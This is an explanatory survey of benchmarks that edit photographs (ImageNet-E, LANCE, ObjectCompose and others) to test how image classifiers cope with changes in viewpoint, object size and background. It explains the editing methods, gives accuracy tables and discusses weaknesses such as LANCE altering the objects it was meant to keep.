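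Ruan and colleagues calculate each model's loss relative to its ImageNet accuracy. The largest BLIP-2 loses 19.5 points and CLIP ViT-B/32 loses 43.5, which makes BLIP-2 look far more robust to viewpoint. Most of this difference comes from how the two models handle renders. Relative to IM3D, they lose 25.8 and 29.4 points, though BLIP-2 still keeps a greater share of its accuracy, 69% against 50%. Oddly, CLIP ResNet-50 scores 2.5%, far below the 15.7% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

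BLIP's score of 70.7% on IM3D also casts doubt on its result for PUG: ImageNet, where it scored below 1% on every factor, about the level of guessing among 151 classes. Both datasets use rendered objects, so a fault in the test set-up seems more likely than BLIP recognising the objects in one and none in the other.

### Few classes and odd places

Good 3D models exist for only some ImageNet classes. PUG: ImageNet covers 151 of the 1,000, ImageNet-V+ covers 100 and ImageNet-V covers 85. Most of these classes are manufactured objects. Dong and colleagues say ImageNet-V mainly lacks animals and other things that change shape. PUG: ImageNet includes a few animals, such as "cat", "bear" and "wolf", but none of ImageNet's many dog breeds. None of these sets therefore tests the fine distinctions that lower scores on ImageNet-Sketch.

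Exact labels do not guarantee that the object is visible. PUG: ImageNet does not filter out images in which scenery hides the object. Like out-of-class images, these unfairly lower a classifier's accuracy.

Because every object appears in every environment, PUG: ImageNet also contains washing machines on the ocean floor and refrigerators in a boxing ring. These combinations help test whether a classifier relies on the background, but they are less useful for predicting errors in a kitchen, where the background is a helpful clue. ImageNet-V's white backgrounds remove that clue, which isolates the effect of viewpoint but makes every image look like a catalogue photo.

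Older training data is unlikely to contain exact copies of newly rendered pictures, but it could still contain close matches. Sketchfab and BlenderKit show previews of their 3D models online, so a dataset collected from the web may well include pictures of the same objects that appear in these test sets.

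## ImageNet-E: changing an object's size, position and background

Unlike PUG: ImageNet and ImageNet-V, ImageNet-E consists of edited photographs, all of which show animals. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba, cut each animal out along its outline, then shrank, moved or turned it, or changed the background. Every edited picture has an unedited original, so they could compare a model's accuracy before and after each edit.

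ImageNet-9, an older test with a few broad classes, swapped backgrounds by cutting and pasting with rectangular boxes. Pasting leaves visible edges, which might change a classifier's predictions even if the new background does not. ImageNet-E uses a diffusion model to blend the object into its surroundings.

### From photograph to edited picture

The editing toolkit takes a photograph and a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. The masks come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. To change an object's size, position or direction, the program follows four steps:

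1. An inpainting network removes the object and fills the hole, which leaves a picture of the background alone.
2. The program scales, shifts or rotates the object and its mask.
3. It adds noise to the background picture, up to step 25 of the diffusion process.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step. After each step, the program puts the object back with a matching amount of noise.

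The fourth step uses a simple blend:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o} + (1-M) \odot x^{b}$$

Here $x^b$ is the partly denoised background, $x^o$ is the picture with the resized or moved object, noised to about the same level, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. Because the object is put back at every step, the model keeps adjusting the surroundings to fit it, while the object's pixels still come from the photograph.

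Scaling an object by a factor $s$ keeps its centre in place. If the centre is at horizontal position $c$, a point at $u$ moves to $su + (1-s)c$. With $c = 110$ and $s = 0.5$, an ear at 160 moves to 135. Halving the width and height quarters the area, so an animal that filled 20% of the picture now fills 5%.

Background editing skips the removal step. The program adds noise to the whole photograph up to step 50, then steers the denoising towards a busier or plainer texture while putting the original object back each time. Its measure of complexity is

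$$L_c(x) = \sum_k \lvert \mathcal{F}(x)_k \rvert$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients to fine stripes. $L_c$ adds up the strengths of these waves. A row of four pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1 scores 4, while 2, 0, 2, 0 has the same average brightness and scores 8.

This measure applies to a clean picture, but the program has a noisy one, so it first estimates the clean picture $\hat{x}_0$ from the noise $\hat{\varepsilon}$ that the model predicts. It then shifts the next denoising step along the gradient of $L_c$:

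$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad x^{b}_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu + \lambda \Sigma \nabla L_c(\hat{x}_0),\, \Sigma\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance of the model's ordinary step. A positive $\lambda$ makes the background busier and a negative one makes it plainer. The group first tried counting only the fine waves, but this tended to produce noise instead of texture. When it included all waves, the results agreed with a standard texture measure based on how neighbouring pixels differ in brightness.

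Two other edits also change the background. One replaces it with the background of a randomly chosen ImageNet picture. The other replaces $L_c$ with the loss of a surrogate classifier, so that the diffusion model draws a background that makes the correct label less probable. This second edit tests something close to a worst case, as ImageNet-V does.

### The set and its checks

ImageNet-E has 47,872 pictures, made by applying 11 edits to each of 4,352 animal photographs from 373 classes. Five edits concern the background, including a control that leaves it unchanged. Four resize the animal to cover 10%, 8% or 5% of the pixels, or to be as large as the frame allows. One moves the animal to a random place, and one rotates it by a random angle. The position edit starts from the 5% version because a larger animal would have little room to move.

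ImageNet-E uses animals because animals often appear in nature without messy backgrounds, and it leaves out classes such as stoves and mortarboards. The original images are easier to classify than most of ImageNet. ResNet-50 classifies 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 76% to 77% of the full validation set.

The checks on the edited pictures were statistical. With random backgrounds, the FID between ImageNet-E and ImageNet is 15.57, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9. For size edits, blending with the diffusion model gives an FID of 32.59, compared with 50.64 for plain pasting. Two OOD detectors gave similar scores to ImageNet and ImageNet-E. Recomputing a ResNet-50's internal averages on the test pictures usually raises accuracy on corrupted photographs, but it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on the two ImageNet-E edits tested.

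Li and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-E stays close to ImageNet's distribution. This seems fair for texture and image quality, but less so for composition. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that objects in ImageNet's validation photographs are mostly near the centre and fill about half the picture on average. A dog that covers 5% of the frame, or lies at a random angle, is out of distribution in size or orientation even if the image looks natural.

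### How much accuracy each edit costs

The table gives accuracy on the original photographs (%), then the drop in percentage points for each edit. The averages are over the 14 networks with ordinary training in the main comparison. CLIP is the ViT-B/16 version, used zero-shot.

| Network | Originals | Control | Plainer | Busier | Misleading | Random background | 5% size | 5% size, moved | Rotated |
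|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 29.9 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| ViT-B | 95.4 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 26.6 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Swin-B | 96.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 21.4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Average of 14 | 94.6 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
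| CLIP | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 21.6 |

(The paper's abstract puts the average loss from busier backgrounds at 9.23 points, slightly more than the 8.5 that follows from its own table.)

Shrinking the animal to 10% of the picture lowers accuracy by 5.3 points on average, and shrinking it to 5% lowers accuracy by 17.3. Moving the small animal to a random place lowers it by another 4.1 points, so most of the loss in the position column comes from the smaller size.

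Networks that are more accurate on the original images tend to lose less accuracy, as do larger networks within a family. EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained with extra data, lost the least, with an average drop of 4.9 points over the ten edits other than the control. Losses also vary between classes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 47 points on black widow spiders but much less on squirrel monkeys, which usually appear among leaves and branches. The group found that animals with thin limbs on plain backgrounds were the most vulnerable. Thin legs are also hard to outline, so errors in the masks may contribute.

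To check whether the results held beyond animals, the group edited 10,919 photographs from 919 classes. ResNet-50 lost 16.5 points from the background edit and 25.0 from shrinking the object to 5%. Both losses were three or four points greater than on the animal photographs, and larger networks again did better.

### The cost of the editing itself

As a control, the program adds noise to a photograph and removes it with $\lambda = 0$, so nothing steers the background. The 14 networks lose 1.3 points on average, which Li and colleagues call negligible compared with the effect of the edits. This loss is about 15% of the average loss from busier backgrounds and just over 20% of the loss from plainer ones.

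The loss from plainer backgrounds is surprising, because the group expected them to make objects easier to see. The edit may remove useful context, such as the water around a fish. Steering the diffusion model may also leave generator artifacts, which would not show up in the control because it involves no steering.

The control also leaves out the inpainting and rescaling used in the size edits. The edit that enlarges the animal includes both, and it lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on average. This edit is an imperfect control because a bigger animal is probably easier to recognise and hides more of the inpainted background. A better one would put the animal back at its original size and place. Still, 1.8 points is far less than the 17.3 lost at 5% size, so most of that loss probably comes from the smaller object.

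The editing itself affects CLIP more, with a loss of 4.9 points on the control compared with 0.8 for ViT-B, which has the same architecture. With busier backgrounds, CLIP loses 6.9 points more than ViT-B, but subtracting each model's control loss reduces the gap to 2.8. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP is less robust to these edits because some of its capacity is used for OOD images. Sensitivity to the diffusion model's reconstruction would explain much of the difference on backgrounds without that assumption.

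They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, which raised its score on ImageNet-E from 62.1% to 77.2% and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A, R and Sketch. They take this contrast as further evidence that ImageNet-E is close to ImageNet. But fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the original photographs by 13.7 points, nearly as much as the 15.1 gained on ImageNet-E. It made CLIP better at classifying these animals in general but did little for its robustness to the edits, since the average loss from editing fell only from 19.1 to 18.3 points.

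### Robustness training that helps elsewhere

The next table compares ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Adversarial training uses photographs with tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. Stylised training uses photographs repainted in other textures, so that the network has to rely on shape. "Debiased" training uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and teaches the network both labels. Losses are again in percentage points, and the last column gives the average loss over the ten edits other than the control.

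| Training | Originals (%) | Control | Busier | Random background | 5% size | Rotated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 25.1 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial | 82.0 | 0.7 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Stylised | 91.6 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 17.0 |
| ANT | 91.9 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| DeepAugment | 92.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 15.3 |
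| AugMix | 93.5 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 14.7 |
| Debiased | 93.3 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 19.3 | 25.0 | 14.2 |
| Modern recipe | 94.6 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 11.8 |

Adversarial training does the most harm. The adversarially trained network loses more points than the ordinary ResNet-50 despite starting more than ten points lower, and the losses grow when training allows larger pixel changes. Yet it has the smallest loss on the control, so a network can be insensitive to the diffusion model's reconstruction and still do badly when the object shrinks or turns. One possible cause is greater reliance on backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues cite work by Moayeri and others which found that adversarial training makes networks depend more on cues that merely accompany an object, such as water behind a sea lion.

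Stylised training lowers ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, but increases its accuracy loss on small animals from 21.3 to 24.2 points. Heat maps of the parts of the picture that drove each prediction showed that the stylised network often focused on the right object but still named it wrongly. For instance, it took a small sea urchin for an acorn, which has a similar outline and can be told apart only by its texture. A network trained to ignore texture would plausibly struggle most when the object is too small for its shape to be clear.

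The differences between the other methods are small. ANT, which beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, is half a point worse than ordinary training here, and AugMix is one point better. Each row describes a single trained network, so gaps this small may disappear if the networks are retrained. The modern recipe, which combines standard augmentations, helps more than any method designed for robustness.

The group also put the animals on strongly patterned backgrounds. With leopard print, ordinary ResNet-50 lost 35.5 points and the adversarially trained one lost 56.9. Leopards are an ImageNet class, though, so a network that predicts "leopard" has recognised something that is in the picture. This objection doesn't apply to a background of Chinese trigrams. There, ordinary ResNet-50 lost 28.4 points and every variant except the modern recipe lost more, including the stylised network, which classified a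 goldfish as a dishwasher.

Li and colleagues then tried to make ResNet-50 more robust by swapping backgrounds during training, using the 8,781 training photographs that have masks. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet, from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E, by 2.9 points on ImageNet-A and by 1.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch. These are useful gains from so few masks, but the gain on ImageNet-E is no larger than the gain on ImageNet's unedited photographs, so it is weak evidence that the network became less sensitive to backgrounds in particular.

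### Limits and later work

The toolkit cannot edit a photograph without a mask, and its results depend on the diffusion model, which draws people badly. According to the paper, these two limitations are why ImageNet-E is small and contains only animals.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tests VMamba and MambaVision, networks that scan the patches of a picture in sequence, on ImageNet-E. With the animal at 5% size, VMamba-B scored 86.0%, Swin-B 83.4% and ConvNeXt-B 86.7%. Each edit has 4,352 pictures, so the margin of error on these scores is about one point. VMamba-B's lead over Swin-B is therefore probably real, but VMamba-B and ConvNeXt-B are too close to rank.

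Their ResNet-50 scored 86.8% on busier backgrounds, against 79.3% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the original paper. The difference is almost certainly due to the training recipe. Their network scored 94.55% on the unedited photographs, exactly the same as the original paper's ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, and its other scores were within 0.7 points of that network's. This close match suggests that results on ImageNet-E are reproducible.

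A common criticism of complexity guidance is that it offers little choice of background. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the toolkit's frequency-based loss in *ObjectCompose*, and describe the new background in words instead. A larger $\lambda$ can make the grass behind a dog busier, but it can't be used to request a snowy street.

ImageNet-E also never combines a small object with a new background. Fatima and colleagues did this for all 1,000 classes in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut out each object by its bounding box, resized it and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own inpainted background or a random one. The table gives the accuracy (%) of two ResNet-50s, one trained without augmentation and one with a modern set of augmentations.

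| Object's share of the picture | Training | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | plain | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 1/16 | augmented | 49.1 | 38.5 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| 1/4 | plain | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| 1/4 | augmented | 72.9 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 36.4 |

A random background lowers the plain network's accuracy by 19 points when a central object fills a quarter of the picture. When the object fills a sixteenth, the drop is 30 points, which leaves less than a quarter of the original accuracy. Testing size and background separately therefore understates how much accuracy falls when both change. Augmentation raises accuracy when the object keeps its own background but lowers it when the object is in the corner of a random one. This weakness does not show up on ImageNet-E, where the modern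 recipe does best.

The exact figures in *Corner Cases* are less reliable than the overall pattern, because each pasted box has visible edges and carries some of the old background with it, and the paper has no control for pasting. Accuracy was even lower when the outlines came from an automatic segmentation program, which the paper attributes to poor outlines of small, thin objects such as insects. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background, its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background rose from about 7% to 54%. Some of that gain may come from learning to spot pasted boxes.

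Mask-based editing is also used beyond classification. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* tests programs that outline objects. It changes properties such as an object's colour or material but keeps its shape, so the original outlines remain correct for the edited pictures.

ImageNet-E has not replaced ImageNet-9, the cut-and-paste test it was meant to improve on. *LeVLJEPA* (July 2026), which introduces a new way of training image and text networks together, still used ImageNet-9 to measure robustness to backgrounds. It reports the highest accuracy and the smallest losses in accuracy among the networks it compares, but handling pasted edges better would also improve a network's results on that test.

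## LANCE and ObjectCompose: editing photographs with text instructions

A counterfactual image is the same picture with one thing changed, for example a dog sled in mist instead of sunshine. Unlike ImageNet-E's toolkit, text-guided diffusion models can make such a change from a text instruction, and two groups have used them to build tests. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) changes one element of a photograph's caption and regenerates the whole picture from the new caption. *ObjectCompose* (Malik and colleagues) masks the object and redraws only the background. Malik and colleagues also tested LANCE, and their results suggest that it alters the object too. If so, a classifier that seems to mislabel an edited picture may be correctly labelling what the picture now shows.

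### Editing the caption

LANCE first uses the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe the photograph. A language model, LLaMA-7B, then rewrites one element of the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the kind of picture (photo, painting, sculpture). For example, it may rewrite a caption about a hockey puck on a wooden table to describe a marble table, a rustic puck, a thunderstorm or a painting. Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for this task on about 600 examples from GPT-3.5. LANCE needs no masks and, unlike the related tool Dataset Interfaces, no human-written list of changes.

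It may also replace the puck with a basketball, which would make the label "hockey puck" wrong. A filter therefore compares the meaning of the edited words with the label and drops the edit if the two are close. A second filter drops edits that barely change the caption's meaning.

In a manual check of 500 edits, 89% were of the requested type. The label filter had a false-negative rate of only 1.6%, but because it compares words, it can miss an edit that removes the labeled object along with another. In one image labeled "space bar", which is an ImageNet class, an edit turned the typewriter into a stapler. The space bar disappeared too, but the edit passed because "stapler" isn't close in meaning to "space bar".

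### Turning a photograph back into noise

Changing one word of a prompt can make a diffusion model draw an entirely different picture. To edit a particular photograph, the program first has to find noise from which the model will regenerate that photograph. This is called inversion. It relies on a form of denoising that adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture:

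$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the predicted noise and $\hat{x}_0$ is the estimate of the clean picture, calculated from it as in ImageNet-E's background editing. Inversion applies the same formula in the other direction:

1. Start from the photograph, in Stable Diffusion's compressed form, and its caption.
2. Predict the noise in the current version and estimate the clean picture.
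3. Recombine the two using the weights for the next, noisier step.
4. Repeat until almost nothing but noise remains, recording every stage.

Suppose one value in the picture is 0.750 at a step where $a = 0.81$, the next step has $a = 0.64$, and the network predicts noise of 0.50. The clean estimate is 0.591 and the noisier value is 0.773. If the network predicts 0.50 again when the program reverses the step, the program recovers 0.750. But the network now receives a slightly different input, so it may predict 0.52 instead, which would give 0.745.

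Such errors add up over 50 steps. Caption guidance magnifies them, because it exaggerates the difference between the noise predicted without the caption, $\varepsilon_\varnothing$, and with it, $\varepsilon_c$:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\varnothing + 7.5\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

Predictions of 0.40 and 0.42 give 0.55, well above both. LANCE corrects for this with null-text inversion, which adjusts the vector representing the empty caption separately at each step until the denoised result matches the stage recorded during inversion.

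The program can now denoise the same starting noise under the edited caption. To preserve the layout, it reuses attention maps from the original picture, which record how the words and the parts of the picture relate to each other. Reusing the maps for more steps keeps the result closer to the photograph, while a new background needs more freedom. LANCE tries six settings and checks the results with CLIP's image network $E_I$ and text network $E_T$:

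$$s = \cos\bigl(E_I(x') - E_I(x),\; E_T(c') - E_T(c)\bigr)$$

The score $s$ measures whether the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. If the picture's vector shifts by (1, 1) and the caption's by (1, 0), $s$ is 0.71, the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. LANCE discards pictures that score below 0.2. The paper prints the formula as one minus this cosine, but it keeps high values, which only makes sense for the cosine itself. LANCE also discards a picture that still matches the old caption better than the new one. Both checks use the whole picture, so neither detects whether a change to the background also changed the object.

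### What LANCE's edits cost

Prabhu and colleagues edited photographs from 15 ImageNet classes, including dog sleds, howler monkeys and seat belts, for which classifiers rely heavily on the surroundings. Filtering left 781 edited pictures. As a control, they inverted the photographs and regenerated them with their original captions. As a baseline, they replaced a random word in each caption. The table gives top-1 accuracy (%).

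| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated, same caption | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Regenerating the photographs lowers scores by at most 0.4 points, so inversion alone does little harm. The edits lower them by 4.2 to 8.0 points. With 781 pictures, the margin of error on a score near 80% is almost three points, and probably larger here because some of the pictures are edits of the same photograph.

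A classifier can become less certain without changing its answer, so the group also calculated a sensitivity score from the probability $p$ given to the correct label:

$$\Delta p = \lvert p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x') \rvert$$

The score is 0.6 whether the probability of "dog sled" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 or rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so it measures how strongly a classifier reacts to an edit in either direction. On average, background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes to the kind of picture.

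Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits within each class and looked for groups to which the model was highly sensitive. ResNet-50 became less confident about dog sleds when the dogs changed breed, even to other breeds that commonly pull sleds. It also had trouble with sunglasses in paintings. They then applied the change from photo to painting to all 15 classes, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell, often by a lot, in every class except "baseball player". The painting result agrees with earlier ImageNet-R results for ImageNet-trained networks. A fixed test set would be unlikely to contain images that test for the dog-breed effect.

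Fifteen people also rated a sample of 50 edited pictures. Their ratings averaged 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what the edit required and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. They found the original label still plausible for 95% of the pictures, and for 93% of those with an edited background.

That is a good result for an automatic method, but the remaining 5% matters because the losses in accuracy are small. ResNet-50 classifies 79.9% of the originals correctly. If it would have had the same accuracy on the pictures that lost their label, and is now marked wrong on all of them, those pictures account for 4.0 of its 5.8 lost points. The same calculation for ConvNeXt gives 4.3 points, slightly more than its whole loss. These are upper estimates based on only 50 pictures, but most of the measured loss could come from wrong labels.

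### Redrawing only the background

ObjectCompose uses FastSAM to make a mask outlining the object in a photograph, and BLIP-2 to write a caption. A version of Stable Diffusion trained to fill in missing regions then takes the photograph, the mask and a text prompt, and redraws everything outside the object.

Malik and colleagues chose the photographs carefully. They began with about 30,000 ImageNet validation images that seven networks mostly classified correctly. They dropped classes of picture where the object and background run together, such as mountain tents, which left 15,000. From these they kept 5,505 photographs with very accurate masks, from 582 classes. This set is ImageNet-B, and it comes with four kinds of natural background change:

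- The class-name prompt is "A picture of a" followed by the object's name.
- The caption prompt is BLIP-2's description of the original photograph.
- The colour prompts ask for a vivid red, green, blue or multicoloured background.
- The texture prompts ask for textures described as intricate, colourful or distorted, for example.

For colour and texture, the published scores come from whichever of four prompts reduced accuracy the most. This choice matters for texture, where average accuracy over the seven networks ranges from 89.0% with the mildest prompt to 80.2% with the harshest.

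For a subset of 1,000 photographs, the group also optimised the background to mislead a ResNet-50. Starting from the caption prompt, the program runs most of the denoising as usual. It then adjusts the partly denoised picture $z$ and the caption's vector $e$ to raise the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{z,\,e}\; L\bigl(f(x'(z,e)),\, y\bigr)$$

ObjectCompose repeats this step 30 times, generating the finished picture and measuring the loss each time. Unlike ordinary adversarial noise, these changes have no size limit, because the mask is meant to keep the object unchanged.

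The table gives top-1 accuracy (%). CLIP and EVA-CLIP, a variant with a more stable training method, classify zero-shot. The last column covers only the smaller subset.

| Model | Original | Class name | Caption | Colour | Texture | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 89.4 | 83.2 | 2.0 |
| ViT-S | 98.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 32.1 |
| Swin-S | 98.8 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 31.7 |
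| ConvNeXt-B | 99.2 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 89.5 | 42.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, with registers | 99.1 | 97.9 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 84.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 79.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| EVA-CLIP E/14+ | 95.8 | 95.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 73.3 |

(Registers are extra tokens that help a transformer keep background clutter out of its internal summary.)

Some of the loss was inevitable, because ResNet-50, ViT-S and Swin-S were among the seven networks used to choose the photographs. Their original scores of around 98% are therefore higher than they would be on new pictures of the same kind. The optimised backgrounds lower ResNet-50's accuracy most because they target it, but they also cut the accuracy of the other ImageNet-trained networks in the table by more than half.

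The caption column is the most informative because its prompt describes the scene already in the photograph. EVA-CLIP loses 7.2 points with the caption prompt and 7.5 with the harshest colours, and the DINOv2 model loses 4.1 and 4.5. These strong models therefore lose nearly as much accuracy when the program redraws roughly the same scene as when it adds the harshest colours. The loss with captions may come from generator artifacts or from useful background context that was missing from the caption. ResNet-50 and ViT-S, however, lose much more accuracy with colours and textures than with captions.

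Networks trained to ignore texture do particularly badly. On coloured backgrounds, DeiT-S, a small transformer, loses 9.8 points after ordinary training and 24.7 after training on stylised pictures. On the smaller subset, a ResNet-50 loses 10.3 points after ordinary training and 32.9 after adversarial training. Stylised and adversarial training also increased losses on ImageNet-E's small objects, so the weakness is not specific to one editing program.

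### Whether LANCE changes the object

Malik and colleagues ran LANCE on their 1,000 photographs, asking only for new backgrounds. The average accuracy of the seven networks fell from 97.7% to 85.4%. They then blanked out the background in both the originals and the LANCE versions, leaving only the object. If LANCE had changed only the background, accuracy should have been the same on both sets of cut-outs, but it was 84.4% on the originals and 71.6% on the edited ones.

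The networks lose 12.8 points on the objects alone and 12.3 on the full pictures, so the altered objects could account for the entire loss. The test may exaggerate the problem, since a change that is harmless in a full picture may matter once the surroundings are removed. Also, if an object moved slightly and the program cut it out with the old mask, part of it would be cut off. Even so, a loss this large is hard to explain if the objects stayed the same.

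These results are compatible with LANCE's own checks. The control shows that inversion preserves a photograph when the caption stays the same, so the damage probably comes from the new words, which can affect every part of the picture. The raters judged whether the label was still plausible, which is an easier standard than whether the object was unchanged. A howler monkey with a different face and fur is still plausibly a howler monkey. If a classifier calls it a chimpanzee, that may be a real mistake, or the classifier may be right if the new face looks like a chimpanzee's. In either case, the prediction is not evidence that the classifier relies on the background.

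LANCE's scores therefore fit the modest claim that classifiers do worse on plausible variations of a photograph. They are poor evidence of which element caused a failure, although finding that out was the reason for editing one element at a time. This problem affects the dog-sled finding less, because that edit was meant to change the dogs.

### What a mask cannot prevent

A mask stops the editing model from repainting the object but doesn't control what appears around it. The class-name prompt asks for a picture of the object, so the model may draw a second one in the background. Malik and colleagues tested for this indirectly by blanking out the object and classifying what was left. The figures are top-1 accuracy (%), and the CLIP row is an average over seven models.

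| Background only | Original | Class name | Caption | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.1 | 34.6 | 24.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 51.4 | 66.7 | 50.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |

With the class-name prompt, the redrawn background reveals the class more often than the real one did. The outline of the blanked-out object can't be the main reason, because it also appears in the colour and texture pictures, where accuracy is below 10%. The model has evidently painted in more of the object, or more of its usual surroundings. This probably helps explain why CLIP's average accuracy on full pictures rises by 3.8 points with the class-name prompt. Another reason, suggested by Malik and colleagues, may also be that the diffusion model uses CLIP's own text network and so draws images that match CLIP's associations.

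The object can also grow past its mask. When it fills only a small part of the picture, the prompt may turn the area next to it into more of the same object. ObjectCompose left out photographs with small objects and enlarged the masks slightly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. It also compared FastSAM's outlines of the objects before and after the pictures were redrawn. The overlap was above 80% for 90% of the pictures with coloured backgrounds, but for only 65% of those with class-name backgrounds. Objects that grew or were duplicated could explain the lower figure, though FastSAM also makes mistakes.

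An unwanted object from a different class would unfairly lower a classifier's score. Malik and colleagues argue that this is rare. EVA-CLIP scored 88.3% on the coloured backgrounds with its usual text template, and 92.95% when the template mentioned a vivid, colourful background. Malik and colleagues also inspected the remaining errors and blamed complex patterns more often than extra objects. The inspection is the better evidence, since a more specific template could raise the score whether or not the pictures contain extra objects.

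Shadows and reflections usually fall outside the mask, so the model has to redraw them, but the light on the object doesn't change. A dog photographed at noon may appear on an evening street with bright fur and a shadow pointing the wrong way. The accuracy tables can't show how often this misleads a classifier. Physical realism is also a problem in newer editing programs, and *PICABench* (2025) is a benchmark for it.

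Fatima and colleagues found that their inpainted backgrounds still contained cues to the label even after the object was removed. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) had people supervise the inpainting of 1,137 ImageNet backgrounds, and six classifiers still named the missing object in an average of 13.3% of them. Some of the remaining cues are legitimate context, such as a reef behind a missing fish.

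Bersch and colleagues used these backgrounds to measure how accuracy loss depends on the mismatch between object and scene, which neither LANCE nor ObjectCompose controls. They pasted in objects from other classes and ranked them by their distance from the background's original class. A classifier's last layer holds one vector for each class, and the distance between two classes is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, averaged over ten classifiers after rescaling. By this measure, two similar birds are closer than a bird and a television. Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the furthest. Natural scenes accounted for most of the decline, and the trend reversed for some scenes with human surroundings. Distances based on word meanings or on a hierarchy of terms gave different curves, so a background that looks absurd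 to a person is not necessarily the hardest for a classifier.

### Benchmarks made with newer editors

Some editors follow a direct instruction, such as "make the sign square", and need no mask or inversion. They existed when LANCE came out in 2023, but the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 use newer and more capable ones. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) introduced one of these, and Google's Nano Banana and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit are others. Most of the newer benchmarks test vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, not ImageNet classifiers, and many of these benchmarks change the object on purpose.

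For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They made 64% of the 452 edits with Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual eraser. Three people who didn't know which pictures had been edited then answered the same question as the models, whether the part was visible. The researchers re-edited 21 pictures because at least two of the three people still saw the part or found the editing too obvious.

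The people answered correctly on 97.6% of the final edited pictures. Nine models released in 2026 were right on 94% to 100% of the originals but only 40% to 70% of the edited pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70.1%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%. Because people had confirmed that the part was gone, the models' errors can't be correct answers to a botched edit, as they might be in LANCE. An earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), found a similar weakness with pictures such as a five-legged puma. Five models were always right on the originals but averaged 25.1% on the altered versions when asked whether the animal had four legs.

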